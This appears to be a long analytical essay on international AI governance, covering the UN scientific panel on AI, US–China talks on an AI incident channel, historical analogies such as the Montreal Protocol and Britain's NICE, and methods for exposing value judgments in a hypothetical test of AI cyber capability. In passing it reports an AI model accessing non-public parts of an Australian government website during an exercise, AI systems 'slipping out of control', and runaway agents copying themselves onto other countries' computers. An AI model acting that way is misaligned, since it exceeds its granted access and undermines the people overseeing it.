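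Other people made recommendations anyway. When the report came out, Guterres urged leaders to act on it "together, and without delay", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A few days later, in an interview in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Ressa said that AI needed a multilateral solution and asked whether the UN's member states would act. She is entitled to her views, and the scientists who know most about a danger can be expected to have opinions about it. But a government that dislikes multilateral solutions will have noticed that she called for one.

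Tucker and colleagues complain, more seriously, that the panel doesn't explain why it gives frontier AI and catastrophic risk more prominence than the everyday harms of existing systems. They point out that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They don't doubt anyone's integrity, but say that readers can't tell whether the emphasis reflects considered judgment or just who happened to be on the panel. The executive summary isn't quite as lopsided as this suggests, because its discussion of risk begins with sexual deepfakes, mental health and misinformation. But the panel says it chose to focus on "some of the most pressing" risks and opportunities without saying how it chose them.

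The panel says its mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus, but the report is thin on disagreements too. The panel describes its conclusions as a broad consensus and doesn't require members to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues object that this obscures differences that governments need to see. Forty experts from 37 countries can't have agreed about everything, and the 1995 climate summary was most useful where it reported a lack of consensus.

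They also ask whether governments filter the text as they do at the IPCC. The report's disclaimer answers that the panel had "full discretion" over its contents, though a disclaimer is easier to write than a procedure. The panel names its donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and a fund connected with technology wealth, but gives no amounts or conditions. Nor does it publish its members' declarations of interest. Tucker and colleagues say plainly that none of this is evidence of capture. (One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.)

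The instruction to synthesize existing research creates a subtler problem, because the panel can inherit that research's biases and gaps. In 1995, the IPCC's economists could say they were only reporting the literature, which valued poor people's lives at less than rich people's. The AI panel depends on literature that companies largely fund. Tucker and colleagues observe that the panel warns about developers testing their own products, but relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them for its claims about what AI can do. If nobody has studied a harm in Burkina Faso, a faithful synthesis will have nothing to report about it, however many Africans are on the panel. The panel can at least point out such gaps, as it does for languages and the environment.

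### What happened in Geneva

The report's first test came within a week, at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7. The resolution that created the panel also created this meeting as its political counterpart, so that governments would argue separately from the scientists supplying evidence. More than 3,000 people came, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

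Tanner and colleagues report that organizers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over the previous six months. Governments were the only group to put capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. A shared report could hardly remove this difference in priorities, because nobody was disputing the facts. A ministry can accept every finding about deceptive AI agents and still consider computers a higher priority than tests.

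The United States took part only at working level, through a White House adviser who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. The EU called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. Secretary-General Guterres proposed a child safety pledge and renewable power for all AI data centers by 2030. He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, but the panel can't address those in its next report because the resolution limits both the panel and the dialogue to non-military AI.

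The meeting produced a chairs' summary and a proposal, but no binding commitments. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the proposal, a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would connect existing efforts to govern AI without creating a world regulator. Costa Rica suggested a modest start by 2027, with shared terms, comparable risk classifications and compatible ways of reporting incidents. Chatham House calls these "technical, not overtly political measures", and admits that they cannot constrain the United States or China. The word "technical" fits a common format for incident reports better than a common classification of risks, which requires deciding how serious a wrongful arrest is compared with a stolen database.

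The panel had some effect. Tanner and colleagues summarize a private discussion held afterwards, without naming the speakers. Participants said the panel's report had extended the UN's account of AI beyond capacity building to safety and security. More than one also saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. A second dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly can then reconsider the terms of both bodies in its session that begins that September, so the governments whose conduct the panel describes will decide whether it continues.

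The non-prescriptive mandate helped to get Russia, China and most of America's allies to support one body, and it gave a minister from a small country a free account of the evidence that no company or superpower had approved. It can also stop scientists from passing off their own policies as findings. But it only rules out recommendations. The members still have to decide what to count, leave out and put first, and the disputes of the 1990s were about such decisions.

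### Why ozone was easier

The expert panels of the Montreal Protocol have a much better record, though they are more willing to make recommendations. Governments signed this treaty in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member later joined, and the world has since eliminated about 99% of the controlled substances.

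The treaty requires governments to review their controls at least every four years in light of the latest evidence, which three panels supply. One covers the atmosphere, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the third, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, covers substitutes and their costs. Governments don't approve the panels' reports line by line.

The technology panel does the work most relevant to AI. When a country asks to keep using a banned chemical, the panel's experts examine the request and recommend an answer, and the governments then decide. In 1992 the governments agreed to exempt a use only if it was necessary for health or safety or critical to the functioning of society, and had no workable alternative. Asthma inhalers containing CFCs met this test for years, until manufacturers developed replacements.

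"Critical to the functioning of society" is a heavily value-laden phrase, but the governments chose it in open negotiations before they asked engineers to apply it. They had also decided which chemicals to eliminate and by when. Developing countries got about ten extra years and, from 1990, a fund to pay for the change. Engineers could then assess whether a particular foam would insulate a refrigerator without reopening the question of who should pay for it. The technology panel even estimates how much money the fund will need.

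Many of the experts worked for the industries that used or made the chemicals. Their competing interests reduced the danger of this, because companies that sold the replacements had as much to gain from a ban as others had to lose. If someone falsely claimed that no substitute existed, an expert whose company sold one could contradict them. The AI panel's four industry members are in a different position because their employers, though fierce competitors, all sell AI.

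The system could still fail when a rich country wanted something badly enough. American strawberry and tomato growers relied on methyl bromide, a pesticide that developed countries were due to give up by 2005. The United States pressed for large exemptions and was allowed to use more than a third of its 1991 amount that year. The dispute forced governments to call a special meeting in 2004. Experts could estimate how well the alternatives worked, but a grower and an environmentalist could accept the same estimate and still disagree about how much lost profit made an alternative unworkable.

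Ozone was an easier problem in other ways. A few large companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were available or close, and nobody expected refrigeration technology to help win a war. The UN's AI panel isn't to blame for lacking these advantages. But governments in Montreal chose to argue over the goal and who would pay before giving the experts questions they could answer.

Governments have made no such bargain for AI. They haven't agreed on which capabilities are too dangerous to release or on who would compensate a country that had to wait for them. If someone asked the panel whether a hospital in Senegal should get an exemption from a limit on frontier models, its members could describe the hospital's needs and the model's failures in detail. But they would have no agreed test for granting the exemption, and writing one would mean making a decision that belongs to governments.

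## What is gained by keeping international AI talks technical?

The United States and China haven't reached an agreement on AI like the one on ozone, but in September 2026 they reached a smaller one. They agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, and they kept their dispute over chips out of it. People who want international talks to stay technical can fairly argue that rivals often reach deals like this only because they don't have to settle everything first. The deal is also a good test of their arguments because the two governments left so much of it unspecified.

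### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Talks about AI guardrails at a summit in May ended with nothing signed, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). On September 20, China's vice premier, He Lifeng, tried again in New York with Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI and placed it within their regular trade consultations. These talks are technical only in a loose sense, because the people running them are tariff negotiators.

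At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, President Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) mentions only "artificial intelligence".

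The name could affect what the channel is for, even though it looks like a harmless way to keep two leaders happy. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary by Wang Zhiyuan, retells a CNN report about a near miss that spring. American military analysts had asked a chatbot about a Chinese cargo ship, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off to support a boarding when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. Neither government has linked the incident to the new channel, though Wang points out that the New York talks began two days after CNN's story. A chatbot that makes up a ship's cargo is not superintelligent, so an official could argue that a channel for "SI incidents" doesn't cover this kind of error.

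EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents belong on it, or what either side should do after a warning. Wang adds that the two sides hadn't settled who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security. These gaps matter because AI incidents are common. Wang cites a British organization that recorded 306 cases of AI systems slipping out of control in July. Officials would have to make about ten calls a day to report them all. If they reported only catastrophes, the channel might go unused for years, and neither side would know whether the other had nothing to report or had set a higher bar.

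Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, suggested using the November round to fill these gaps. Under its proposal, the two governments would define a "major risk", set deadlines for reporting and decide what happens to a side that doesn't report.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He referred once to "any military decisions" and once to major operations, which are quite different promises. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said the two leaders wanted at least minimum guardrails but hadn't gone into what "minimum" meant.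 It isn't clear whether officials held the promised round of the dialogue, or what it produced if they did. On November 24 Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month.

### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

In a 1995 article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained how people with opposed values can reach agreement. Suppose three legislators want to protect an endangered plant. One thinks people have duties to nature, another wants to keep an ecosystem stable, and the third hopes the plant will yield a medicine. They can pass the same law without discussing their reasons. If they had to agree on a theory of nature first, they might never vote. Sunstein also thought such agreements were easier on the losers, who give up one decision without renouncing their beliefs.

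The United States and China can both want an incident channel even if they fear different consequences. Bessent told CNBC that he wanted both sides to agree on the main risks, such as runaway agents and non-state hackers, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026). An American official may fear that a runaway agent will empty a bank, while a Chinese official may fear that it will weaken the Party's control. The two names similarly let each government use its own word and still attend the same meeting.

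But Sunstein also described the opposite case, in which people agree on a general principle but disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone accepts that murder is wrong, but that doesn't settle the argument about abortion. The promise to report "serious incidents" is an agreement of this kind. The governments have agreed on the wording but may still differ in practice, even though practice was supposed to be easier to agree on.

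The United States and the Soviet Union were able to agree on rules for their warships without agreeing about communism. In the 1960s their ships harassed each other at sea and sometimes collided. In 1972 the two governments signed an agreement that barred captains from aiming guns at the other side's ships in mock attacks or firing objects toward them, and required them to signal before maneuvering nearby. Naval officers from the two countries met each year to go through complaints, and they kept meeting after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The agreement worked because a captain could tell whether he was obeying it. But it did not cover submerged submarines, which both navies wanted to keep secret, and American and Russian submarines were still colliding in the early 1990s.

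The case for keeping talks technical therefore holds when they cover specific practices. But if negotiators use a vague word because they can't agree on a precise one, they only postpone the disagreement until the first incident.

### When experts change what governments want

Sunstein's negotiators keep the aims they came with, but the political scientist Peter Haas argued that experts can change those aims. In a 1992 article he described "epistemic communities", networks of professionals whose knowledge governments recognize and need. When ministers don't understand a problem, they turn to these experts, give them jobs and gradually come to see the national interest as they do. If a network has members in several countries, their governments start to want similar things.

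Haas's main case was pollution in the Mediterranean. Israel and its Arab neighbors, and Greece and Turkey, joined a common plan in 1975 despite having much worse quarrels over other things. Algeria's president had said in the early 1970s that he would oppose environmental measures that meant less bread for Algerians. But a United Nations agency supplied laboratories in poorer countries with equipment and training, marine scientists gained influence in their own ministries, and Algeria became a supporter. The case is also evidence against the criticism that technical framing narrows what people discuss. Many officials had thought mainly of oil from tankers, and the scientists got them to deal with sewage and industrial waste from the land as well, although this was much more expensive.

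Nuclear arms control is a case closer to AI. In the same 1992 collection, Emanuel Adler argued that American strategists helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses by persuading first Washington and then Moscow that such defenses would make war more likely. The treaty lasted thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002 under a government that didn't share the strategists' belief.

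Haas defines an epistemic community as one whose members share values as well as beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy they want to promote. The Mediterranean ecologists thought the sea was worth saving, and that helped them succeed. Anyone who uses Haas to defend technical talks therefore concedes the content claim, that technical advice contains value judgments, and is arguing that these particular experts make good ones.

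It is also doubtful that AI has such a community yet. Chinese and Western scientists have signed warnings together, but researchers still disagree about which dangers are most serious. Experts also have the most influence when governments are unsure what they want, and the American and Chinese governments are already sure they want to win the AI race. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. That seems about right for now, though it is much less than the Mediterranean scientists achieved.

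### When a danger becomes a badge

Some people who work on AI safety want to stay technical because they fear that AI risk will become a marker of party loyalty, as gun control did in the United States. Once a belief shows which side a person is on, evidence has little effect, because changing one's mind looks like disloyalty. Each new government then undoes what the last one did. The same can happen between countries if caution about AI comes to be seen as a Chinese or American position.

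American opinion on climate change split along party lines even as the physics became more certain. In 1997 roughly half of Republicans and half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two in five Republicans did.

The danger of polarization is real, but the climate case casts doubt on technical framing as a remedy. Few issues have been presented more technically than climate change, yet opinion still split, because cutting emissions threatened large industries and fitted one party's view of government better than the other's. Action on ozone also drew on scientific panels, but it had the added help of companies with substitutes to sell. A technical frame can keep an issue out of political dispute while little money is at stake, but AI has involved large sums for some time.

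The remedy can also become political. One suggestion is that safety advocates keep some distance from research on biased AI systems, because many Americans associate that research with the left. This may be a sound tactic, but it means choosing which harms to keep away from based on which voters care about them. A woman who was refused a loan by a biased system would be right to call that a political choice.

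The argument has held up somewhat better between governments so far. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). American legislators who want safety rules may soon have to explain why Xi wants them too. Yet neither leader disowned the incident channel, probably because a phone line seems merely technical. If the two governments had announced it as the first step toward a world regulator, Trump would presumably have rejected it.

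### If everything is political

Defenders of technical talks also argue that if every description of a risk leaves something out and helps somebody, so does the description the critic prefers. A fault that every option shares can't be a reason to reject one of them, so they conclude that calling a safety test political is not an objection to it.

This refutes the slogan, which people do use, but it doesn't address the careful version of the critics' case, which compares the technical frame with another workable one. To answer that version, a defender has to make the same comparison.

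Any agenda for the US–China talks favors someone, but both governments accepted the narrow technical one. Greer said that chip controls weren't on the agenda, which suits Washington because it can keep tightening them while it discusses accidents. If the agenda had included chips, Beijing could have offered cooperation on safety in exchange for hardware, and Americans would have complained that China was setting conditions on preventing disasters. If it had included surveillance in Xinjiang, Washington would have gained a platform to criticize China, and Beijing would probably have left. China came to New York even though, on September 8, American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models.

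That is some evidence against the fifth premise of the critics' case, that the people who choose the technical frame could choose another. It isn't proof, because nobody tried a wider agenda and saw it fail. He and Bessent also spent much of their time in New York on tariffs, a highly political subject. Rivals can clearly discuss politics, but they seem to find it harder to let every issue depend on every other.

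### The Herceptin dispute

All of these arguments assume that a question given to technical experts stays with them. The best test of that assumption comes from Britain's National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), set up in 1999 to judge which drugs the National Health Service should pay for. In 2005 the drug company Roche announced that Herceptin, until then a treatment for advanced breast cancer, could halve the rate at which an aggressive form of early breast cancer came back. European regulators hadn't yet licensed that use, so NICE couldn't begin its appraisal. Local health boards decided case by case, and whether a woman got the drug could depend on where she lived.

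*Depoliticisation, Resilience and the Herceptin Post-Code Lottery Crisis* (Wood, 2015) describes what followed. National newspapers ran 87 articles on Herceptin in October. Patients, helped by a public relations firm, delivered a petition with 34,000 signatures to Downing Street. Patricia Hewitt, the health secretary, said she wanted the drug widely used, told local boards not to refuse it solely because of its cost and asked NICE for a fast-track appraisal. In early November NICE announced a quicker procedure, and Herceptin was the first drug to go through it.

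Wood wanted to know whether ministers had also influenced the verdict. He used a freedom of information request to get the emails between NICE and the health department that mentioned Herceptin, and found only 25 in 16 months. The eight from the worst two months were all about handling the press. He also interviewed 16 people involved, and the insiders among them described an ordinary appraisal.

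He attributes this to two layers of protection around NICE, which he calls "institutional double glazing". The formal layer was a procedure in which NICE appointed a committee of outside practitioners to appraise drugs. Once the department had referred a drug, it was one of several bodies that could send in comments, which NICE then published. The informal layer was deference, which a former adviser in the department expressed by asking what ministers know about such things.

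The evidence has limits, some of which Wood points out. Emails don't record phone calls, and a couple of interviewees thought the department might have rung NICE once and been rebuffed. NICE's own executives had good reason to describe themselves as independent. A bigger problem is that NICE recommended Herceptin in August 2006, as ministers had hoped, so the case doesn't show whether its insulation from ministers would have survived a refusal. Ministers also got their fast track, so NICE protected how it weighed the evidence, but the order in which drugs reached the committee was open to pressure.

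Shielding a technical committee from public pressure can help people with little political influence. Suppose a health board has £1 million left to spend. It could give 40 women a drug costing £25,000 each, which would gain them 30 years of healthy life between them, or fund a less newsworthy kidney program that would gain 60. Only the women have a petition. A committee that ignores the newspapers protects the kidney patients, who are the weaker party here, better than a minister facing an election would.

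However, the committee also needs a standard for how much a year of healthy life is worth. In those years NICE generally used a range of £20,000 to £30,000. It had adopted that range itself, without a vote in Parliament, and patients whose drugs cost too much could not vote out the people who set it. The protection was therefore useful when the committee applied the standard, but it also made the choice of standard less accountable. In December 2025 ministers raised the range as part of a deal with the United States over drug tariffs. Elected politicians made that decision, but not through the kind of public debate that a critic of NICE would have wanted.

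International AI talks have almost none of the protection from political interference that NICE had. The government had agreed to leave NICE alone, and NICE had a published procedure and had built up trust over years. In the US–China dialogue, a treasury secretary and a vice premier answer directly to their presidents.

### What staying technical costs

Talks without such protection can stop suddenly, even if they are technical. When Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China canceled several series of military talks and suspended talks on climate change, which have nothing to do with Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defense ministers and Beijing declined, although the phone line was working. An AI incident serious enough to need the new channel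 would probably come at a similarly tense moment. The writer Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes cites, warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Another drawback is that a postponed issue may never come back. This isn't always bad. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set aside the question of who owns Antarctica, and more than 60 years later nobody has settled it and scientists still work there in peace. But under the treaty, nothing a country does while it is in force can strengthen or weaken its claim, so no country loses by waiting. No such rule covers AI. On a November 6 call, He Lifeng expressed serious concern to Bessent and Greer about recent American trade restrictions, according to Xinhua's *何立峰与美财长、贸易代表视频通话* (2026). Ten days later, Washington further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers.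 The longer chips stay out of the AI dialogue, the more such moves change what the two countries would be bargaining over if they ever included them.

The talks also disadvantage the countries they exclude. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, one of OpenAI's models got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records. A line between Washington and Beijing would not entitle Australia to be called about such an incident. Yuyuan Tantian wants more countries to have a voice in such talks, but its case is less persuasive because China's own proposals gain so much from a larger audience. The method also works partly because it excludes countries, since adding Australia, Kenya and 50 others would bring in their priorities and the talks would no longer be small or technical.

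### When the defense succeeds

Keeping talks technical is easiest to justify when the danger would hurt both sides no matter who is ahead, as a runaway agent would. It helps if negotiators can describe what each side must do precisely enough for an official on night duty to follow. The questions they set aside should be ones that can be delayed without favoring anyone. The people who lose out also need somewhere else to raise their complaints, which for most countries would have to be the UN or a national parliament.

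An incident channel could meet most of these conditions if the two governments wrote down what counts as an incident. They could agree to call each other within, say, six hours if an agent copies itself onto another country's computers, even if they disagree about the worth of democracy. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports Bessent's plan to share methods for testing models before release. That plan also has a fair chance of success, as long as each side shares only methods that it wouldn't mind the other using.

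The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, wants the dialogue to turn next to what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The case for keeping talks technical does not extend to such requirements. Engineers from both countries could agree on how to run a test, but requiring developers to pass it means setting a risk threshold, which depends on how each government weighs a disaster against a delay. The requirement would also cost the two countries' companies different amounts. If the negotiators call the threshold a technical detail and leave it to the engineers, the engineers will either go beyond their instructions or send the decision back to the negotiators.

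## How can the value judgments be shown without giving up technical work?

If negotiators don't want engineers to set a risk threshold by accident, they have to find the value judgments in a technical task before they hand it over. Scholars and officials have developed several procedures for this, mostly for disputes about pollution and climate change. To compare them, suppose two rival governments and a few others meet to discuss frontier AI, and one agenda item is "agree on a test for dangerous cyber capability".

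Engineers could test a model's hacking ability by letting it attack mock computer networks and counting how many it breaks into. But before anyone builds the networks, somebody has to decide whose systems they imitate, what level of human skill to compare the model with, who sees the results, and what happens to a model that fails the test. Part of each choice depends on evidence, part needs negotiation, and part can stay open.

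| Choice | Evidence can settle | Governments must negotiate | Can stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose systems are the target | What software hospitals, banks and power companies run | Which kinds of systems the test protects | Which country's systems matter most |
| Skill baseline | How much the model helps attackers at each level of skill | Which attackers the test is about | Why each government fears them |
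| Who sees the results | How much a published result would help an attacker | Who gets the score, and who gets the details of the attacks | Whether to publish everything once the flaws are repaired |
| What follows from failing | Which safeguards bring the score down | What score counts as failing, and the minimum response | Whether to ban such models altogether |

Engineers would still have plenty to do if the test's value judgments were acknowledged, because most of the work is in the evidence column. Governments can run the test without agreeing on anything in the last column.

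### Separating the estimate from the decision

American regulators had a similar problem with toxic chemicals in the 1970s. They fought with companies and public-interest groups over substances such as saccharin and formaldehyde, and their methods for estimating risk came under attack. Congress asked for a study, and in 1983 a National Academy of Sciences committee published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually called the Red Book.

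The committee distinguished between risk assessment, which uses the facts to estimate how a substance affects people's health, and risk management, in which officials decide what to do by weighing that estimate against economic, social and political concerns. But it thought assessment also involved policy choices. If the evidence comes from animals given high doses, for example, scientists have to choose a formula to estimate the risk to people exposed to low ones, and the data may not favor one formula over another. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy". It wanted agencies to make them in advance, through written guidelines, and to explain in each assessment why they had chosen their method over others. It also advised against moving assessment to a separate organization, because assessors and officials need to talk to each other.

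For the cyber test, guidelines would set how long the testers may work and whether a partial break-in counts. Setting these rules beforehand is especially valuable between rivals, because it prevents either side from waiting for the results and then arguing for the method that favors its own model. Diplomats would decide what happens if a model fails.

The procedure fails if nobody sets the threshold between passing and failing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores AI developers' safety policies, describes one policy that included a promise to measure how accurately models answer biology questions but didn't specify what accuracy would be concerning. Other developers have been more specific. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that companies have published thresholds meant to trigger responses such as pausing deployment or tightening information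 security. Governments could choose among these responses without asking an engineer which is right.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certification method meant to make it impossible to leave out the acceptable probability of failure. A public authority first sets that probability and the conditions in which the system will work, a step Levy and Perl call "a normative act". A statistical tool then calculates an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, and the resulting certificate has meaning only in relation to the published probability. They model the method on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours, and demonstrate it on an automatic braking system.

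This is the clearest separation of the two jobs in any recent AI proposal, but it wouldn't work for the cyber test. The tool treats failures as random and deliberately excludes malicious attacks, whereas a hacker keeps looking for the one approach that works. Rival states also have no common authority to set the number for them.

### Letting affected people frame the question

The Red Book's approach guided many federal agencies for more than a decade, but bitter disputes continued. In 1996 another committee argued in the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* that agencies had concentrated on getting the science right and neglected "getting the right science", meaning research on the questions that matter for the decision.

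Its clearest example is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed permanent store for America's most radioactive waste. The government spent billions of dollars, much of it on estimating whether the waste would leak. Many opponents were asking questions that even a perfect estimate would not have answered, such as whether the country needed a permanent store yet and whether it was fair to put one in a state that had no nuclear power plants and had already hosted the nation's nuclear tests.

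The committee therefore wanted affected people to help formulate the problem from the start and to stay involved as the analysis raises new questions. It called this an analytic-deliberative process. Affected people often know things that experts have missed. In East Liverpool, Ohio, some residents worried that the final risk analysis of a waste incinerator would come only after test burns. They thought that by then so much money would have been spent on the plant that the government couldn't refuse it, whatever the analysis found.

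That worry applies to the cyber test. If testers see a model only after its developer has signed up customers, failing the model becomes very expensive. A hospital's computer staff might also care less about whether a model can break in than about how many days they will have to repair a flaw before someone exploits it. Engineers could measure that time too, if asked.

But hospital staff don't usually attend meetings between rival states, and their governments may not speak for them. More generally, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that many AI risk frameworks urge developers to involve affected people, but systematic methods for doing so are limited or little used. Participation also doesn't guarantee that the results will last. In California, a project to rank environmental risks invited a wide range of citizens, who got it to pay more attention to which communities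 bore those risks. According to the National Academies, opponents later had the project's conclusions overturned, arguing that it was unscientific to consider certain risks to human welfare.

### Widening the options

Both American committees focused mainly on how to study a risk. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke focuses more on how experts use their authority afterwards. He describes four roles. A pure scientist stays out of policy, a science arbiter answers factual questions, an issue advocate argues for a favored outcome, and an honest broker sets out the options open to decision-makers. Pielke does not object to open advocacy but condemns "stealth issue advocates", who present their political preferences as science.

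In *Devaluing Science*, Adler (2007) quotes Pielke's definition of the honest broker as someone who tries to "expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice". Decision-makers then narrow the choice according to their own values. Pielke compares the broker to a travel website that lists the available flights. He thinks committees fill this role best, because one person rarely knows enough or sees an issue from enough sides.

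The National Academies describe a 1990s project on Florida's Everglades that worked in much this way. More than 100 scientists started from the condition people wanted the wetlands to be in, and considered risks to endangered species, drinking water and sugar growers. They came up with policy options nobody had considered before.

For the cyber test, an honest broker would first ask whether the governments need a shared test. They could instead exchange methods and test their own models, ask a third country to do the testing, or warn each other before releasing a model with strong hacking skills. A delegation that would reject a shared test might accept one of these.

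Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and policy, objected in American Scientist (2008) that experts sometimes do more good by narrowing the options. In 1984 a British commission proposed allowing scientists to experiment, under state regulation, only on embryos up to 14 days old. Jasanoff thinks this negotiated limit served both science and the public in a dispute that might otherwise have paralyzed them. The cyber test may need a similar line that is clear and acceptable even if no evidence singles it out. A broker who keeps adding options could prevent the meeting from drawing that line.

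It can also be hard to tell a broker from an advocate. Pielke accuses even the IPCC of stealth advocacy, according to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology. Any list of options leaves some out, and the person who writes it may not notice what is missing.

### Mapping several paths

A list of options also doesn't show where each one leads. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of policy paths*, want scientific assessments to trace the consequences of several policies and state the values and uncertainties behind each. They reject the idea that politicians can set the goals and leave scientists to find the means, because learning what the means will do can change people's minds about the goals.

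They illustrate this with the goal of keeping global warming below 2°C at the lowest cost. Suppose governments choose carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy, and energy companies respond by burning a lot of fuel made from crops. Clearing land for the crops could release more greenhouse gases, and food prices might rise. Governments would then have to add food security to their goals, and might reconsider the 2°C limit. The researchers' job is to trace these effects, with help from the people affected, before the public debate and the decision. Later, they check what the chosen policy did.

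Applied to the cyber test, a small map might look like this:

| Path | Value it puts first | What the governments would do | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect civilians | Preventing harm to bystanders | Test models on mock hospitals and power networks, and delay any that fail | Defenders get useful models later |
| Avoid surprises | Stability between the rivals | Test for attacks on each other's networks, and warn each other of failures | Other countries hear nothing |
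| Keep control at home | National sovereignty | Run separate tests and share only the methods | Nobody can compare the scores |

The last path is close to Dong Ting's preference for several competing systems of governance. The map can also lead delegates to change a goal. For example, delegates on the first path might want to give every hospital the full results, then learn that the results amount to instructions for an attack. They would probably settle for releasing the details after repairs.

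The IPCC's group on cutting emissions, which Edenhofer helped lead, has used part of the method. A 2011 report mapped several disputed visions of energy from crops, and the group's next major assessment explored different levels of ambition without recommending one. Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit that full mapping takes enormous work and that many governments don't want anyone to evaluate their policies. They also accept that whoever selects the paths has a lot of power, and would involve politicians and other interested groups in the selection. At the cyber meeting, both rivals might be glad to leave out a path on which small countries get the results.

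### Stating what a finding depends on

An assessment can also state the value judgment as a condition of the finding, as in "if you weigh the errors this way, the evidence supports this conclusion". This applies Gregor Betz's argument that scientists can hedge their claims until they no longer depend on disputed values.

Scientists already do something similar with disputed facts. The National Academies report that if cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, existing data indicate that one form of dioxin is among the most carcinogenic chemicals. Under another hypothesis, the same data suggest it could be much less dangerous. A $6 million government reassessment in 1994 did not settle which hypothesis was right, but officials could still learn what followed from each.

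Suppose the cyber testers measure how much a model raises the success rate of different attackers on a mock hospital network, and the governments have agreed to call a rise of at least ten percentage points dangerous. The testers can't measure the rise exactly, so they report a range. If the range runs from below ten to above it, a government that thinks clearing a dangerous model is worse than restricting a harmless one will call the model dangerous, and a government that thinks the opposite will not.

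| Attackers | Rise in success rate | If wrongly clearing a model is worse | If wrongly restricting a model is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 20 to 36 points | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| Professional criminals | 1 to 11 points | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
| State hackers | 0 to 3 points | Not dangerous | Not dangerous |

The governments disagree about errors in general, but their disagreement changes the verdict only for professional criminals. They can skip that argument if they care mainly about amateurs. If they care about criminals, more testing might narrow the range enough to settle the matter. They would still have to negotiate which attackers the test is about, and the table is based on a ten-point line that is itself a value judgment.

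As with other hedged findings, testers could not report every possible condition and would have to pick the ones that change the verdict. Each government would still quote the result that suits its own companies. A conditional finding can also be precise about only a minor part of a decision. The National Academies point out that someone deciding whether to permit a waste incinerator has to consider many chemicals besides dioxin and many harms besides cancer.

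### Putting the values into weights

If there are too many conditions to read, it is tempting to combine them into a score. In July 2026, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, presented a tool that scores AI laws and policies on five attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each attribute has its own list of weighted criteria. For safety and security they are:

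| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Testing and evaluation | 25% |
| Incident reporting | 15% |
| Cybersecurity | 15% |
| Human oversight | 15% |
| Whistleblower protection | 10% |
| Outside audits | 10% |
| Physical and individual safety | 10% |

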